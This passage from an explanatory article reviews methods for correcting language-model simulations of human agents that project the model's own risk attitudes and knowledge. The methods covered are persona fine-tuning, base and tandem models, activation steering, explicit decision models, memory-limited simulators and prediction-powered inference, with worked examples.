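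When tested on new personas that combined different attitudes to gains and losses, the trained models changed in the expected direction, but almost entirely for losses. For personas who avoided risk for both gains and losses, the weight Llama gave to losses rose from 0.32 to 0.55. For personas who sought risk for both, it fell from 0.42 to 0.16. The parameter for gains never changed by more than 0.01. The models' scores on a broad test of academic knowledge stayed the same, so the training did little visible harm to their other abilities.

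Even after training, Llama's cautious personas gave losses only about half the weight of equal gains, whereas people usually give losses more weight. Training made the personas differ more from one another but did not bring their loss aversion to a human level. The labels were also a language model's judgements, and Llama labelled nearly all the women risk-averse. Training on such labels could strengthen the stereotype that women avoid risk, and nobody compared the results with choices by real people who matched the personas.

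The new personas' attitudes were also almost explicit. One persona was an entrepreneur who went skydiving and invested in cryptocurrencies. The test therefore shows that the models became better at acting on a stated attitude, but not that they could infer the attitude of a rival who never mentions it.

### Returning to a base model

If post-training creates the default that a model projects, a base model might avoid the problem. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a base model is in effect a mixture of the people who wrote its training text:

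p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) × p(z | c) dz.

Here u is the next remark, c is the conversation so far, and z is everything unstated about the speaker, such as her mood and goals. When c contains little information about the speaker, she could be many kinds of person, so the remarks should vary widely. The range narrows as c includes more about her, but the formula does not make every speaker resemble the same assistant.

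The researchers tested this on five collections of real conversations, using base and post-trained versions of the same models. On three of the collections, they scored how closely the generated remarks matched the human ones, with 1 meaning the two sets are indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the post-trained models much lower. In a travel-planning task, people expressed about 0.9 assigned preferences per remark, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 2.8 to 6.6 for post-trained models. For example, when asked how it was doing, one post-trained model requested outdoor seating.

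Base models sometimes drift off topic, so Kang and colleagues also built tandem models, in which a base model writes several possible remarks and a post-trained model chooses one without editing it. The tandem models kept most of the variety and matched the human order of requests and answers better than either kind of model alone. They need more computation because the base model writes several remarks for each one used.

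None of these tests involved choices between gambles, where a tandem model could bring projection back. Suppose a base model writes ten answers for the bus driver, and six refuse a bet while four accept it. If the post-trained model always picks a refusal because it sounds more sensible, none of the simulated drivers will bet, instead of 40%. Using the base model's probabilities directly would be safer for choices, but even those may be inaccurate, because the advantage base models showed in games of several rounds reversed for lotteries.

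Base models also have trouble leaving out knowledge that the simulated person lacks. Kang and colleagues are exploring a system in which the second model estimates the probability that the person would know a given fact. If the estimate were 30%, the system would accept 30% of the remarks that used the fact and have the base model redo the rest without it. The second model's estimate could itself be biased by the curse of knowledge.

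### Changing the model's internal activity

Steering can make a model more cautious without any change to the prompt. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. The researchers picked a feature that responds to avoidance and caution. If h is the list of numbers passing through a layer and d is the direction associated with the feature, steering replaces h with

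h + a × d,

where the researcher chooses the strength a.

The model chose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and US government bonds. Its probability of choosing the bonds rose smoothly as *a* increased. Telling the model to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse produced sudden jumps. GPT-5.5 also jumped when the researchers changed the prompt in smaller steps, so the problem is not limited to small models. Smooth control would let a researcher increase *a* until the model accepts $25 instead of a 50% chance of $100, as the bus driver would.

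Steering also interfered less than prompting with decisions that had nothing to do with risk. In another test, one project was worth $12 million and the other $7 million, with the same risk. A more cautious agent should still choose the first. The steered model did so at every steering strength, but the prompted model chose the second when the instructions to be risk-averse were strong enough. The prompt also changed the activity of features related to other financial topics. In the fund test, the largest of these changes was about half the size of the increase in risk aversion.

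The measurement of side effects somewhat favours steering because it uses the same kind of feature that steering edits, so it would miss any side effect that the autoencoder doesn't capture. The tests with known right answers don't have this weakness and are better evidence. Blocking attention heads, by comparison, reduced unwanted spillover between choices but also removed about half the intended effect on risk-taking.

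Chen and colleagues report that a steering strength chosen on one prompt produced similar behaviour on related prompts. How far this extends is uncertain. When Kocielnik and colleagues steered other models by a different method, very little of the effect carried over from one gambling-like task to another. Chen and colleagues showed that their method can control a model's attitude to risk, but they did not compare the steered choices with people's, so they did not show that it can find the right attitude for a given target.

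Another of their results shows how easily a correction can rely on hindsight. Gemma read news from the 2008 financial crisis and predicted a rise in the interest rate on three-month US government debt, whereas professional forecasters expected a fall. The model had overlooked the central bank's response. When the researchers strengthened a feature associated with central bank intervention, it predicted a fall. But they chose the feature after seeing the model's mistake, and a forecaster in the next crisis would not know which feature to strengthen. The mistake was also a wrong theory of markets, so correcting it is no evidence that steering removes projection.

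CoBRA, a toolkit presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, calibrates biases. It measures how strongly a simulated person shows a bias in classic social science experiments and adjusts the model until the bias reaches the level the researcher has chosen. This avoids the on-or-off effect of naming a bias in the prompt. The researcher still has to know how strong the bias should be for the target, and the bias has to carry over from the experiments to the situation she wants to simulate.

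Steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their best models usually do not provide. A researcher who wants to use steering may therefore have to work with a less capable model.

### Giving the target a separate model

A researcher can use an explicit model of the simulated agent, such as a formula or rule, to determine its choice instead of correcting the language model's judgement. The language model then only reads the description.

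Suppose the bus driver once refused $20 in place of a 50% chance of $100, and on another occasion accepted $30. If constant relative risk aversion describes her, the sum she considers as good as a chance p of winning X dollars is

c = X × p^(1/(1−r)).

Her two choices put r between about 0.42 and 0.57, so the formula gives an 80% chance of $200 a value between $119 and $136. She should refuse a sure $110 instead of the gamble and accept a sure $140, although the gamble's expected value is $160. The language model's own attitude to risk doesn't affect this calculation, but it could distort the result if the model had to estimate r from a vague description.

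The formula may also not match how she chooses, but her refusal of the $20 rules out one alternative, the heuristic of comparing only the worst outcomes. The answers to a few well-chosen questions can show which rule to give the system.

An explicit model is useful even when there are no data on the rival, because it can use a distribution drawn from other people instead. Suppose a plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning $100 at trial, and the defendant would also pay $25 in legal costs if the case went that far. Earlier research on similar plaintiffs suggests that 40% would settle for $25, 35% would want $37, and 25% would want $50. The defendant can make only one offer, and if the plaintiff refuses it, she expects to lose $75. Offering $25 costs her an average of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 75 = $55, offering $37 costs $46.50, and offering $50 costs $50. If she wants to minimise her expected cost, she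 should offer $37, whatever her own attitude to risk would be in his place. The accuracy of this result depends on how closely this plaintiff resembles the earlier ones.

Language models can often use information about how an agent reasons. When researchers told models how many steps ahead an opponent would reason, most of them found the best response. Having a model predict a student's mistakes before simulating that student also brought its exam scores much closer to those of real students.

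The same approach works for knowledge if the system limits what the model can see. Models told to answer a reading test as a typical fifth-grader had scored far above real pupils, so Balog and Bakken built a simulator with a small memory. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The system then removes the text, and the model answers the questions from those facts alone. In a second version, the model sees the question first and looks for at most two relevant facts.

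| Model and method | Distance from pupils' average score, in points | Correlation with which questions pupils find hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, persona prompt | 28.5 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, four facts | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, two facts per question | 23.8 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4, persona prompt | 28.7 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, four facts | 12.9 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4, two facts per question | 27.1 | 0.40 |

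Balog and Bakken took the limits of four and two from research on working memory rather than fitting them to the pupils' answers, so the improvement in the average is less likely to be an accident of this dataset. The method also removes some of the information that the model would otherwise project onto the pupil, instead of asking the model to ignore it.

But simulated pupils whose average score was close to the real pupils' did not necessarily get the same questions wrong. The version with four facts came closest to the pupils' scores but was little or no better at predicting which questions they would find hard. The other version improved those predictions but left most of the gap in scores. Keeping facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the most important ones. This suggests that the limit itself produces most of the benefit, and that the simulator does not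 reproduce how a child decides what to remember.

The limit also applies only to information in the text. The model keeps its vocabulary, its general knowledge and its skill at eliminating wrong options, so the method would do much less for a test of facts that the model learned in training. But the method needs only a few extra calls to the model and no answers from the pupils, so it is one of the few corrections a researcher could apply to someone she has never tested.

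### Correcting the estimate with a human sample

A researcher who needs only an average can leave the simulator as it is and correct the final figure. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general way to do this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. The researcher simulates a large number N of people. She also asks a smaller random sample of n real people, and has the model simulate those same people. If f(X) is the simulated answer for someone with description X, and Y is a real person's answer, then

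corrected estimate = (average of f(X) over the N simulated people) + (average of Y − f(X) over the n real people).

Suppose a researcher asks 10,000 simulated customers whether they would buy an insurance policy, and 80% say yes. For a group of 200 real customers, the model predicts that 78% will say yes, but only 60% do. The prediction for the real customers is 18 points too high, so the researcher subtracts 18 points from the simulated 80% to get a corrected figure of 62%.

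If the 200 people are a random sample of the population, the correction removes the average error whatever its cause. The model may have projected its own caution, relied on a stereotype or given the answer that sounded most respectable. The correction doesn't remove projection from the model, which will make the same mistakes in the next study.

The correction has its own uncertainty. When the real and simulated samples are independent, the variance of the corrected estimate is

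Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

With 10,000 simulated customers the first term is tiny, so the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts the individuals in the human sample. If it wrongly predicts yes for 40 of the 200 customers in that sample and no for 4, the variance of Y − f is 0.22 − 0.18² = 0.188, and the 95% interval is about 62% ± 6.1 points. The 200 people alone would give 60% ± 6.8 points, so adding the simulated customers makes the estimate only slightly more precise.

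If the model's predictions were unrelated to who said yes, the interval would widen to 8.9 points, and the researcher would get a narrower one by ignoring the simulation. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying every simulated answer by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. In the first case the best weight is 0.64, which gives an estimate of 61.3% and an interval of 5.7 points. In the second case the best weight is 0, so the estimate uses only the human answers.

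David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon recommend this combination of real and simulated participants for social science and call it a mixed subjects design. The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for them. With the best weight, the combined data are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

real people. In the first case ρ is 0.55, so the 200 customers and 10,000 simulations are worth about 285 customers. Even an unlimited number of simulations would raise this only to 288. At ρ = 0.3, which may be more realistic given how poorly models predict individuals' survey answers, the figure is about 219. Whether that justifies the method depends on whether 19 more interviews would cost more than the simulation. The researcher must also not train the model on the 200 people's answers, because it would then look more accurate on them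 than on everyone else.

The method fails when the human sample comes from a population other than the one of interest. The corrected estimate is then off by the difference between the model's average error in the population of interest and in the sample. Projection makes such a difference likely because it pulls simulated agents towards one default, which moves some groups further than others.

Suppose the 200 customers were all students, and the researcher wants to know about retired people, 90% of whom would buy the policy. The model's own answer is always yes, and it has a weight of w = 0.45 in each prediction. For the students, the model predicts 0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 100 = 78%, which is 18 points above the true rate of 60%. For retired people it predicts 94.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. Subtracting the students' 18 points from that prediction gives 76.5%, which is 13.5 points too low,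 three times the original error.

If the researcher knew that projection was the only cause, she could reverse it instead of subtracting a fixed amount:

true share = (simulated share − w × default) / (1 − w).

For the retired people this gives (94.5 − 45)/0.55 = 90%, which is the right answer, although she never interviewed them. She could measure the default by asking the model without a persona, and estimate w from the students. But the formula works only if w is the same for both groups and nothing else distorts the answers. In the simulated survey of Singapore, the correction would have required very different values of w for different questions, so a researcher could not safely use a w estimated from one question on another, let alone on a rival she had never observed.
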